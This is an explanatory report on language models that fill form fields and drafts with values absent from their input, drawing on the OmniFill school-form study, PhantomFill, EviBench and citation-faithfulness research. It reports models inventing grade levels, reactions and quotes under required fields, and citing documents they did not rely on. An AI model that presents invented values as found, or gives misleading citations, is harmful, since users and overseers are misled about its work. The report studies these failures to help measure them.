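# When a language model suggests facts that are not in its input, and how users can tell

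## What it means for a suggestion to go beyond the input

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces words likely to follow it. Developers use such models to fill in forms, database fields and drafts because one model can put information from a web page, an email or a receipt into the right fields without separate rules for each kind of document. Sometimes the model also fills in a field when the document contains no information for it. That value looks like the others and may well be correct, so users can't easily tell it from the rest.

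A tool that fills in contact forms might copy a phone number from a school's web page. It might also suggest "France" as the country after the user types "Paris" as the city, or "K-5" (kindergarten through fifth grade) as the grades taught at an elementary school whose page doesn't list them. *OmniFill* (Aveni, Fox and Hartmann, 2023) uses the "France" example to illustrate what a form-filling tool could do. A user of the paper's prototype accepted the "K-5" suggestion for a school that turned out to teach K-6.

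The *context* is everything the model receives for one request: instructions, documents, the form's labels, what the user has typed so far, and any completed forms that the tool sends as examples. *Knowledge from training* is what a model can state without finding it in the context. Papers call it *parametric knowledge*, after the parameters, the model's numbers that training adjusts. A suggestion is *grounded* if the context states the value, or if the value follows from the context by reformatting or calculation. Otherwise it is *ungrounded*. The phone number is grounded, and would still be if the tool put brackets around the area code.

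On this definition "France" is ungrounded, because no reformatting turns "Paris" into "France". The step requires a fact about the world, and that fact has exceptions, such as Paris, Texas. The label may seem harsh, since few users would want the box left empty for that reason. But it only tells them whether the context is the place to check a value, not whether the value is good.

### Ungrounded is not the same as false

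The suggestion "K-5" would still have been ungrounded if the school had taught exactly those grades. Most elementary schools teach a typical range of grades, so a guess of that range will often be correct. A grounded suggestion can also be false, as when the model copies a phone number exactly from a page that the school hasn't updated since changing its number.

Researchers usually discuss suggestions that go beyond the input under the term "hallucination", which also covers misstatements of the input itself. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) distinguished two kinds in summaries. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the source document, and an extrinsic one adds material that the document lacks. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) added that extrinsic hallucinations are "not always erroneous" and can make a text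 more informative, though most researchers treat them with caution because they cannot be checked against the source.

The meaning of "extrinsic hallucination" has since drifted. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes extrinsic hallucinations both as text that the input can neither support nor refute and as text inconsistent with the training data. "K-5" meets only the first description, because it fits the training data closely. The term "ungrounded" avoids this ambiguity.

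An ungrounded value can fill a gap in the text or contradict it, and the two need different handling. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example of contradiction in which the context says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998. The answer is true, but it is still a failure if the user's job was to transcribe the document. A user can catch a contradiction by finding the conflicting value in the text. A gap has no such value, so a user who looks for the source of "K-5" will find nothing and be unsure whether they missed a line.

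### Support and reliance

A passage *supports* a suggestion if it states or implies the suggestion. A model *relies* on a source, which can be a passage or knowledge from training, if that source caused the model to make the suggestion. Support and reliance usually occur together, so it is easy to mistake a test of one for a test of the other.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between a correct citation and a faithful one with a question about Germany's capital. The model receives one document stating that the capital is Berlin and another praising Berlin's night-life. It answers "Berlin" and cites the first. The model may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have learned the answer in training and attached the document afterwards because the words matched. Wallat and colleagues call the second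 case post-rationalization. The output is the same in both cases, and the citation is correct. They count a citation as faithful only if the document was among those the model received, supports the statement, and causally influenced it.

Suppose a tool is filling in a school form, and the page it is given says "K-5". If the tool enters "K-5", the page fully supports the entry. But if the model would have entered "K-5" for any elementary school, it did not rely on the page, and the tool may enter "K-5" again when the next page says "K-6". A model can also rely on context that does not support its suggestion. If the context includes three earlier forms, all with "K-5", the model may simply continue the pattern, even though nothing in the context supports "K-5" for this school.

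*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls sources that support an output corroborative and those that helped cause it contributive. It notes that the same passages would corroborate an output whichever model produced it. Anyone with the page and the suggested value can therefore check whether the page supports the value. Checking whether the model relied on the page requires access to the model, either to rerun it on altered input or to examine its internal states. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) examine the contributive question of whether a model drew on its context or its training, and caution that a model can draw on the intended source and still get the answer wrong.

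Wallat and colleagues tested how often Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents, cites passages it did not rely on. They took short phrases from the model's cited answers, added them to other passages, and ran the model again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 57% of the time if it had earlier marked that passage as relevant but not cited it, and 12% of the time if the passage was random.

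Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with stricter scoring. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article on Ledger. When they pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, although the Ledger article was still in the context. Citations moved in this way for 9 to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and for 3% on a fourth set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model that were trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better.

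The 57% and 15% figures differ because they come from different models and different scoring, and neither applies to a form-filling tool. The test also shows less than its name suggests. It detects citations chosen for matching words, which is enough to show that a citation is poor evidence that the model relied on the cited text, but not that the answer came from training.

### Why models fill gaps

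In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It can then assign a probability to every possible continuation. When the page gives "K-6", copying it is by far the most likely way to complete the grades box. When the page gives no grades, the model spreads the probability over the values that tend to follow such a label. For a US elementary school, "K-5" ranks high among them. It is the *typical value*, the one most common for things of that kind.

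The tool then has to put one value in the box. Aveni and colleagues ran their model at temperature 0, which makes it pick the most likely continuation almost every time. If "K-5" held 60% of the probability, the tool would enter "K-5" on almost every run, and the form would not show that other values held the remaining 40%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that pretraining produces errors even if the training text contains no falsehoods. A model that assigns probabilities to statements can also be used to classify them as valid or invalid, by counting those that score above a cut-off as valid. Where facts follow no pattern, as with the birthdays of private people, any classifier will often fail. The proof shows that the model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its rate of classification errors, provided that its probabilities match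 the frequencies in the text and that wrong answers far outnumber right ones. The paper also shows that, in a simplified setting, if 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

Language models rarely get country capitals wrong, because training text repeats them so often. The same applies to inferring France from Paris. The grades taught at a particular elementary school are harder to get right, more like a person's birthday. But a model filling in a form has a real chance of guessing the grades correctly, since a few grade spans cover many schools, while a birthday could be any of 365 dates. That makes it more tempting to reward guessing.

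The proof covers only a model that has just finished the first stage of training. Later training could in principle teach it to leave the box empty or answer "I don't know", which researchers call *abstention*. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead, because most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns 0. Any guess with a chance above zero therefore scores better on average than abstaining, even a guess at a birthday with *p* = 1/365. Of ten prominent tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only a little.

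Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers, an old practice in school examinations. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, a guess earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points on average. When *L* is set to *t*/(1 − *t*) for a chosen confidence threshold *t*, this average is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The table applies this to a "K-5" guess with a 60% chance of being right.

| Confidence threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Average score of the 60% guess | Better choice |
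|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | abstain |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in each question, so that the model can adjust to it. The argument applies even when the model isn't working from memory. A tool that searches documents has the same incentive when the search doesn't find the answer, and so does a form-filling tool when the page doesn't contain the information it needs.

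Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use results from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, to show how scoring by accuracy encourages hallucination. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. The later GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, it scores about −56 points per hundred questions, against about −5 for GPT-5-mini.

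When told that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its share of correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9. Four stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

These results show what the tests reward, but not that the rewards shaped the models. The best evidence for that comes from a smaller experiment. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trained Llama 2 7B on four-way multiple-choice questions with an added option to abstain. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. In one version, abstaining also lost 3. A random guess averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75, which is better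 than −3, and on unfamiliar questions the model drifted towards random guessing. In the other version, which differed only in that abstaining scored 0, the model drifted towards abstaining.

The same paper shows that a model's guesses follow the answers it saw in training. When the correct answers to all the unfamiliar training questions were B or C, the model later defaulted to B and C on unfamiliar questions. The guess "K-5" also takes account of the kind of school, but it too follows the training answers for similar cases. Kang and colleagues also found that "I don't know" has to be paired with unfamiliar questions in training. A model trained this way learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions, while a model that saw "I don't know" equally often, but without regard to familiarity, abstained no more on hard questions than on easy ones.

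Gap-filling is thus a trained behavior, and models differ widely in how often they do it. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models to classify 200 invented species names and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA". The share that a model classified anyway ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct.

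## The school form study: users accepted grade levels the model had guessed

Before language models, form-filling tools had little information from which to guess a value. A browser's autofill repeats what the user has typed into similar fields. Citrine, a research tool, split copied text such as an address into the right boxes. Both could put a value in the wrong box, but only a value that someone had already typed or copied. When Aveni and colleagues compared their prototype, OmniFill, with four earlier tools, only OmniFill could also draw on general knowledge. They described it in October 2023, along with a study of 18 users.

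### How OmniFill produced a suggestion

OmniFill is a browser extension with a sidebar. When the user holds Alt while selecting text on a web page, the extension adds the selection to a "scrapbook". It also adds the page's title, the 500 characters on either side of the selection, and the user's Google searches. The user can preview the scrapbook in the sidebar and delete entries, but can't read the full contents. When the user opens a form and clicks "Suggest with OmniFill", the tool outlines in purple the fields it has suggestions for. Clicking one of these fields opens a small box with the suggested value.

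A program on the user's computer writes a prompt with three parts: the scrapbook; a description of the form, with each field's name, starting value and any edits the user has made; and the forms the user completed earlier, each with its scrapbook text. OmniFill presents the earlier forms to the model as past exchanges in which the right answer was whatever the user finally saved, so users teach the tool as they work. Participants who typed "USA" as a school's country often got "USA" on later forms, while those who typed "United States" tended to get that.

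The prompt instructs the model to list every field and give each one either a new value or the word "false", meaning no change. Aveni and colleagues chose this format for two practical reasons. The model was more likely to end its answer too early when it could list only the fields to change, and copying out every unchanged value cluttered the examples. Neither reason has to do with uncertainty, but because the model could answer "false" for an empty field, the format also contained an *escape value*, an allowed entry that lets a model abstain inside a fixed format. This escape value was ambiguous because "false" also covered fields that already held the right value.

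Another design choice made blank fields less likely. Once a user had edited part of a form, the model sometimes just confirmed those edits and suggested nothing for the rest. OmniFill therefore sent a second request alongside the first, with the user's edits removed, and used its answers wherever the first had produced no suggestion. In the school task, this added at least one suggestion in 38 of 418 cases (9%). The paper doesn't identify the fields these suggestions filled, so some of the guessed grade levels may have come from the second request.

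### The school task

The participants were 21 to 30 years old, with an average age of 24, and all lived in the United States. Each joined a one-hour video call and worked on a remote desktop. Their task was to find school websites and enter each school's name, district, principal, grade levels, enrollment, address and phone number in a contact database. They first did this by hand for a public high school, then watched a demonstration of OmniFill on a second school and practiced with it on the first. They then had about 15 minutes to enter schools of their own choice. The model was OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo.

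The researchers told participants that they could type their own values or leave fields blank. They also asked participants not to spend more than a few minutes on each website, which may have made suggested answers more appealing.

When people filled in the form by hand, they went back and forth between the website and the form, copying a little at a time. With OmniFill, all but one of them began collecting several pieces of information before returning to the form. They selected text loosely and often lost track of what they had collected. On seeing the suggestions, one person said, "Wow, that already knocks out a lot."

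Loose selection helped one participant who had collected the wrong phone number for the school, that of the official who handles its sex discrimination complaints. OmniFill suggested that number, but before returning to the form, the participant selected a block of text on another page that happened to include the main number. OmniFill switched to the main number, and the participant never saw the wrong one. But people who select text loosely may not remember whether it included the grade levels.

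### The guessed grade levels

Some of the websites did not state which grades the school taught, and some participants were reluctant to assume an answer. OmniFill often suggested grade levels anyway. It did so at least once for 15 of the 18 participants, who rarely questioned the suggestions. Only one participant explicitly rejected such a suggestion, and that person had selected so little text that they could see at a glance it contained no grade levels.

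The participant in the "K-5" case accepted the suggestion and went on looking for the school's enrollment. They found it on a "school profile" page and selected the whole paragraph around it, which also gave the grades as K-6. OmniFill changed its suggestion, and the participant noticed and corrected the form. They had not gone back to check the grades, and found the error only because the same paragraph contained both facts.

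Aveni and colleagues never saw the model fill in a wrong street address. One likely reason is that no street address is typical of schools, whereas a typical grade span can easily be a more probable continuation than "false".

Another possible explanation is that the model repeated grade levels from the saved examples. By the time participants chose their own schools, the prompt would normally have contained at least one completed form for a high school, presumably with "9-12" as its grades, and the model may have copied that answer for the next high school. Addresses differ from school to school, so they have no such pattern to repeat. This explanation works less well for "K-5", unless the participant had already saved a form for another elementary school. We cannot tell from the study which explanation is right, but the suggestions are ungrounded in either case.

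The figure of 15 out of 18 is a count of people, not suggestions. OmniFill produced 418 sets of suggestions in the school task, about 23 per participant, so the number of guessed grade levels could be anywhere from 15 to several hundred. Because the sample is so small, the true share among similar users could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 96%.

A bigger gap is that the paper calls the guesses "largely correct" but gives no accuracy figure. Accepting them unchecked might be a sensible way to build a contact list if 95% were right, but it would fill the list with errors if only 60% were. Without that figure, the near absence of rejections is weak evidence of *overreliance*, which means accepting a wrong suggestion that one could have caught. The paper describes one clear case of overreliance among the grade levels, the "K-5" entry.

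### Did participants trust the tool or just agree with it?

Aveni and colleagues write that the "authority" of the system seemed persuasive even where it could not have known what to do. A simpler possibility for the grade levels is that a young American who sees "K-5" suggested for an elementary school may accept it because they would have guessed the same. Some participants were reluctant to assume a value themselves, which counts against this explanation, but the paper doesn't say whether they were the people who later accepted a guess.

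The study's second task, in which participants tidied up phone numbers in a mock staff directory, gives better evidence of deference. Two participants accepted and saved a suggestion that copied a person's phone number into a second, empty phone field. One said, "Oh, yeah, sure. Why not?" Both had handled the same situation correctly before, so they knew what to do but deferred to the tool.

The same task shows that accepting a suggestion doesn't always mean believing it is correct. Sixteen participants received suggestions that changed a phone number from one wrong format to another. Fifteen of them accepted at least one, often because it was closer to what they wanted and they could then edit it. A tool that logs only clicks on "accept" would count these acceptances as successes.

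In the interviews, ten of the 18 participants raised accuracy as a concern about using OmniFill in real life. Many said they would notice obvious errors but might miss a wrong value in the school task. Seventeen still said they would probably use the tool for such work. So participants knew about the risk in general, but this rarely led them to question a particular grade level. Mistakes in the study had no consequences for them, and people entering data for their own employer might be more careful, though they might also be more tired.

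OpenAI shut down the version of the model used in the study on September 13, 2024, according to *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models. Aveni and colleagues later ran the phone-number prompts on the stronger GPT-4, but report no such test for the school prompts. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how often a current model would guess a grade level, a question that later studies of newer models address. The findings about users are probably less dated. As the paper warns, people have less reason to look for errors when a model makes fewer of them.

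### What users infer from filled and empty fields

Apart from grade levels, OmniFill rarely suggested a value that was missing from the scrapbook. If the scrapbook had no enrollment figure, for example, OmniFill usually left that field blank. A user who sees this a few times may reasonably conclude that the tool has found any value it fills in, which was a reliable assumption for addresses but not for grade levels.

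An invented example shows how much the share of guesses among filled boxes can differ between two fields. Suppose the scrapbook contains each field's value for 80 of 100 schools, and the tool always copies it correctly. For the other 20 schools, the tool guesses an enrollment figure 5% of the time and a grade span 80% of the time. It then fills in enrollment for 81 schools, with one guess (about 1%), and grades for 96 schools, with 16 guesses (about 17%). A user who has learned from the enrollment field to trust filled boxes will badly underestimate how many of the grade spans are guesses.

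The OmniFill study did not ask participants whether they reasoned this way, but users of other tools have described doing so. *Learning from AVA* (2026) includes interviews with 20 users of AVA, a tool that answers policy questions from World Bank reports and notifies users when the reports don't contain enough evidence. "If it doesn't know, it will not provide you data," said one, who took this as proof that AVA does not fabricate. Others found the non-answers annoying. The interviewees also said they checked AVA's sources selectively, typically when a claim was surprising, counterintuitive or numerical, whereas a grade level like "K-5" is unsurprising.

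*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook et al., 2020) found that putting warnings on some false news headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate. The experiments involved 6,739 US residents, according to MIT News. Similarly, a blank field can make the filled fields around it seem more accurate, by suggesting that the tool has already sorted out the doubtful cases.

A more direct experiment had mixed results. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 455 people made eight financial decisions with advice from an AI. For one group, the AI withheld advice on two of the first six decisions, and the instructions explained that it advised only when its input was likely to help. The other group got advice every time. On the last two decisions, both groups received advice under the same rules,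 and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option. People who rated their own financial skills highly switched 53.3% of the time if their AI had sometimes abstained and 38.2% of the time if it had not. For everyone else, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference small enough to be chance.

Blanks therefore do not make everyone more trusting. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the rise among self-rated experts to lower mental effort, since they had less advice to weigh against their own opinion. Participants also chose an answer before seeing any advice, whereas someone filling in a school form usually has no answer yet and so has less to compare with the tool's suggestion.

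Users may also draw conclusions from fields left empty. One participant in the OmniFill study could not find the name of a school's principal and selected the assistant principal's name instead. OmniFill correctly suggested nothing for the principal field. The participant then moved on to the next school, apparently taking the blank to mean that the name could not be found. But OmniFill had only the scrapbook to work from and had not searched the website, and the participant already knew that the principal's name wasn't in the scrapbook. The participant may have been about to give up anyway, so this one case is only suggestive.

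*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar effect in medicine. The experiment asked 259 clinicians to treat patients who were short of breath. Each patient could have any combination of three conditions, and an AI estimated the likelihood of each one separately. For one group of clinicians, the AI withheld its wrong estimates, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. For the conditions where this happened, clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% without any AI.

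These clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a withheld estimate did not mean the patient lacked the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have read it that way. They also suggest that the conditions for which the AI showed an estimate may have come to mind more easily. The increase was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in their practice and only 2 points among those who had, although the two groups also differed in age and profession.

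The meaning of a blank field also depends on instructions that the user never sees. When Aveni and colleagues added a sentence to OmniFill's prompt telling the model to provide a useful suggestion for every field, "even if you aren't sure", it suggested a value for every field. They give no counts for this trial, but the model could still have answered "false" to abstain, so the wording alone stopped it from doing so. Removing the option to abstain can have the same effect on newer models. In *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026), ten of the thirteen models tested invented an answer every time when fields were required. Someone who had learned from the original OmniFill that a filled field usually contains a value found in the input would carry that assumption over to the altered version, where the principal's name and the street address could also be guesses.

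## Measuring how often a model fills in a missing fact

Aveni and colleagues did not report how many of the school websites lacked the grades or how often OmniFill left the field blank in those cases, so their study gives no rate of guessing. Measuring that rate requires giving the model inputs known to lack the fact and counting how often it enters a value anyway. Such a value is an *invention*, even if it turns out to be true.

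### Known gaps and matched controls

The simplest way to be sure that a fact is missing is to remove it. For the school form, a tester could collect 60 pages that state the grades, copy each page, and delete the grades from the copy. The tool then fills in the form from all 120 pages, with the same prompt and earlier examples. The 60 original pages are controls, needed because a tool that left every field blank would otherwise get a perfect score.

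Deleting one line may not remove the fact, because the grades could also appear in the page's title, in a news item about the fifth-grade play, or in a completed form that the tool sends as an example. *EviBench* (Shan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) tested questions about products in shopping livestreams, where the same detail may appear in the video, the speech and the product text. In 1,962 of its examples, at least one source was missing and the remaining sources did not conflict. The remaining sources still answered the question in 1,720 of these. Someone therefore has to read each edited page to check that the fact is gone before counting it as a gap.

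Edited pages are also slightly artificial, because a school that never lists its grades may have a sparser website or an unusual grade span, and a model may respond differently to its page. Testing a second set of pages that never listed the grades helps address this, but someone has to read each one in full.

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a test of extracting data from PDFs, distinguishes three states of a field for scoring. A field is *present* if it holds a value, *null* if it is explicitly empty, and *missing* if the output leaves it out. An error is an omission if the correct answer has a value and the field is missing from the output, and a hallucination, which corresponds to what this report calls an invention, if the correct answer is null and the output has a value.

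The difference between null and missing matters to a program that reads the output, because only null shows that the model dealt with the field. The user of a form sees an empty box either way. A test of a form-filling tool can therefore count both as blanks, which leaves four outcomes:

| | Tool enters a value | Tool leaves the field blank |
|---|---|---|
| Page states the fact | correct, or a misreading | omission |
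| Page lacks the fact | invention | correct abstention |

A single accuracy score doesn't show whether a tool's errors are invented values or omissions. Suppose that a tool must fill in 100 fields from pages that state only 80 of the facts. One tool copies all 80 correctly but invents values for 10 of the 20 missing facts. Another invents nothing but omits 10 of the 80 stated facts. Both tools are right on 90 fields if leaving a field blank counts as correct when the fact is missing.

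Many published scores have this problem. The *ExtractBench* of Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), which comes from a company that sells an extraction service, is separate from the other benchmark of that name. It identifies inventing a value for a blank field as the characteristic failure on dense forms and gives credit for a correct null, but its main score combines inventions with every other kind of error. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) uses 995 messages that contain every requested fact, so it can detect omissions but does not penalize a model that never leaves a field blank.

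### PhantomFill: the same gap in three formats

*PhantomFill*, which Usman published in July 2026, directly tests how models handle missing facts in two kinds of input. The first is a set of 40 social media posts that show how many likes and replies they received, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not what anyone wrote. The model has to describe the reaction. The second is a set of 20 customer support tickets that give details such as priority and call length but include a note that nobody transcribed the call. The model has to describe the customer's mood and complaints.

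Each question came in three formats. In the first, the model answered in a few sentences of free text. In the other two, it had to follow a *schema*, a fixed list of fields, types and allowed values. One schema let the model abstain on any field, by answering "insufficient_evidence" where it had to choose from a list and null elsewhere. The other did not allow it to abstain, and required a mood from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes or complaints, and a representative quote.

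Usman reports two rates. The Coerced Fabrication Rate is the share of answers in the required-field format that give concrete values for the unanswerable fields. The Escape Utilization Rate is one minus the share of answers that invent values when the format offers escape values, so it also includes answers that ignored the format and explained the problem in prose.

The table shows how often models invented a reaction to the posts. Each cell is based on 40 trials, except the two schema-format cells for Claude Opus 4.8, which are based on 53 each.

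| Model | Free text | Schema with escape values | Schema with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The effect of the format was clearest in GPT-5.5. Given the same input and question, it invented a reaction once in 40 trials in free text, never with escape values, and every time with required fields. In the required fields, it typically reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed themes from replies it had never received. Free-text trials alone would have given a far too low estimate of how often it invents reactions when fields are required.

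The controls show that the honest answers did not come from general caution. When the support tickets included the transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every required field correctly in all 20 trials.

### Escape values and instructions did not always help

The nine open models, which anyone can download and run, made little use of the escape values. Eight of them avoided inventing a fact in between 0% and 8% of trials, but Gemma 4 26B did so in 40%, so the claim in the paper's abstract that all nine ignored the escape values is slightly overstated.

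One possible explanation is that these models handle schemas too poorly to use the escape value. Usman tested this on five open models with constrained decoding, in which the software blocks any word that the schema does not allow. The models could not reply in prose, but they could always enter "insufficient_evidence" in the fixed-choice fields. All five still invented a reaction in every trial, and none used an escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quote. Two of them entered "insufficient_evidence" in a fourth field, the level of controversy, 12 times in total. In a typical case, the model labelled the reaction positive, listed three themes, made up a quote, and then reported insufficient evidence about controversy. So at least those two models could produce the escape value within this schema, though it is unclear why they used it only for controversy.

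Instructions were also much less effective inside a schema. In an earlier version of the task, telling models not to infer sentiment cut inventions in free text from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the same instruction made no difference to four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5. Phi-4 went from inventing every time to returning null in every field, and Opus rarely invented with or without the instruction. This part of the study had only ten trials per model. Ten inventions in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%, so the instruction may have had an effect that the test was too small to detect.

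Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, found that a similar instruction greatly reduced unsupported claims in free text. Each question had three parts, such as whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires, and whether a given grade average is high enough. The model received reference material covering one, two or all three parts. Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. With two added sentences instructing the models to answer only from the material and to say so if it didn't cover a part, the rates fell to 0% and 6%, respectively. Llama's omissions rose from 1% to 7% of the covered parts, while Haiku omitted nothing.

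Together the two studies suggest that a builder cannot assume a result from a chat window will hold for a form, even with the same model and the same instruction. The builder has to test the prompt with the schema that the tool will use.

### Some fields have room for doubt

When the support-ticket fields were required, GPT-5.5 made up the customer's mood in all 20 trials, complaints in 3, and a quote in none. It described a customer as "frustrated" when the ticket was marked high priority and the customer had called three times before. The model could write "no quote available" in the quote field, but the fixed list of moods had no equivalent option.

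A drop-down menu of grade spans on a school form is like the list of moods. A text box would at least allow "not stated", which is a more honest answer than a guess, though a program that doesn't recognize the phrase may save it as the school's grades.

The rate also depends on what the tester counts. Usman gives GPT-5.5 a rate of 100% on the tickets because every answer contained at least one invented value. Counted by field, the model invented 23 of 60 values, or 38%. Both figures are correct, but users of a form usually accept or reject one field at a time, so the rate per field better describes how often they encounter an invented value.

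### Refusing the form is not the same as leaving a field blank

Haiku's 0% in the required-field format means something different from GPT-5.5's 0% with escape values, because in all 40 trials Haiku explained in prose why it could not fill in the fields honestly. A person would find that helpful, but a program that requires a completed form would treat it as a failure. Opus did the same in 39 of 53 trials, and 7 of its other 14 answers contained inventions. Its invention rate is therefore 13% across all answers, but 50% when prose refusals are excluded. A test should report unusable answers as a third number beside inventions and omissions, or a model that often fails to return a completed form will look better than it is.

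On the tickets, Opus responded more practically, returning a small structured object in its own format with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. The object still broke the schema, but a program could easily recognize it.

The Claude models also behaved differently on the two kinds of input. Sonnet invented a crowd's reaction in 90% of trials with required fields, but never a customer's words or mood. Usman suggests that models may be trained to treat inventing one person's words as more harmful than summarizing a crowd's reaction. The ticket schema also had a field for a word-for-word quote, which made the problem more obvious. Whatever the reason, a low rate of invention on one form is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

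### How far the results apply to school forms

One researcher wrote and ran *PhantomFill*, using synthetic English inputs from two domains. The free-text column depends on another language model's judgment of what counts as an invention, although a second judge agreed with it 93% of the time. The main results don't depend on that judgment because code scored the schema formats.

A larger problem for someone building a form-filling tool is that the test asks about reactions to a social media post. Unlike an elementary school's grade span, these have no typical value, and nobody can check a guess about replies that don't exist. The like count may weakly suggest that people approved, but it can't supply themes or a quote. The test therefore shows how formats affect invention when guessing has almost no value, not how often a model would guess a grade span. That rate could be higher, since OmniFill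 guessed grades far more readily than addresses.

The tested models are also no longer the newest. In *EviBench*, published in November 2026, Shan and colleagues tested OpenAI and Anthropic models no newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, although they used GPT-6 to polish the paper's English. Mohammadi's test, from the same month, used Claude Sonnet 5.5 only to grade older models' answers. The rates in these studies are therefore better treated as a reason to test a current model than as a prediction of its performance.

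*EviBench* does usefully compare both errors in a structured format that lets models abstain. GPT-5.5 abstained on 97.0% of the examples where it should have, and on 16.2% of those it could have answered. Claude Opus 4.7 abstained on 91.0% and 19.9%. This fits GPT-5.5's good record with escape values in *PhantomFill*, but also shows unnecessary abstentions that the tickets did not reveal. The much smaller Qwen2.5-Omni-7B abstained on 15.9% of the examples that required it and on 26.2% of those that didn't, so a blank from that model was, if anything, a sign that the input contained the answer.

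These rates combine missing facts with contradictory ones. Of the 668 examples that required abstention, only 242 lacked the evidence. In the other 426, Shan and colleagues had edited the product text to contradict another source, such as a size chart that gives 52 cm where the text lists 55 cm. Contradictions may be easier for a model to detect than missing evidence.

### Inventions in free-form drafts

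A draft, unlike a form, has no list of fields to check, and inventions in it are subtler. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 documents about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States. They asked five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases. One of them then checked the 40 responses sentence by sentence.

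Twelve responses (30%) contained at least one hallucination: 4 of 10 from ChatGPT, 6 of 15 from Gemini and 2 of 15 from NotebookLM. (The paper's results section swaps the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, but both rates are 40% either way.) Hagar and colleagues recommend tools like NotebookLM that cite their sources. Their sample gives this advice little support, though it may still be good advice. If Gemini and NotebookLM were equally reliable, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about one time in five.

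The tools seldom made up names or numbers. More often, they described a document in ways it did not support, such as "written for a general audience", or stated a senator's opinion about TikTok as fact. The first error resembles the "K-5" guess, since most news articles are written for a general audience. But nobody asked for this description, so no form field prompts anyone to check it.

The study's 30% figure is the share of whole responses with at least one unsupported claim, and a long response has more chances to include one. The study had no questions with known gaps, so the figure does not measure how often these tools fill in missing facts.

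When Mohammadi told models to stay within the material, they mostly stopped inventing facts, but some answers dropped qualifications. Where the material said that most programmes require a score of 6.5, a model might answer that the required score is 6.5. Forms make this error more likely, because a box for the required score has little room for "most". A tester who only checks whether the number appears in the material will miss the error.

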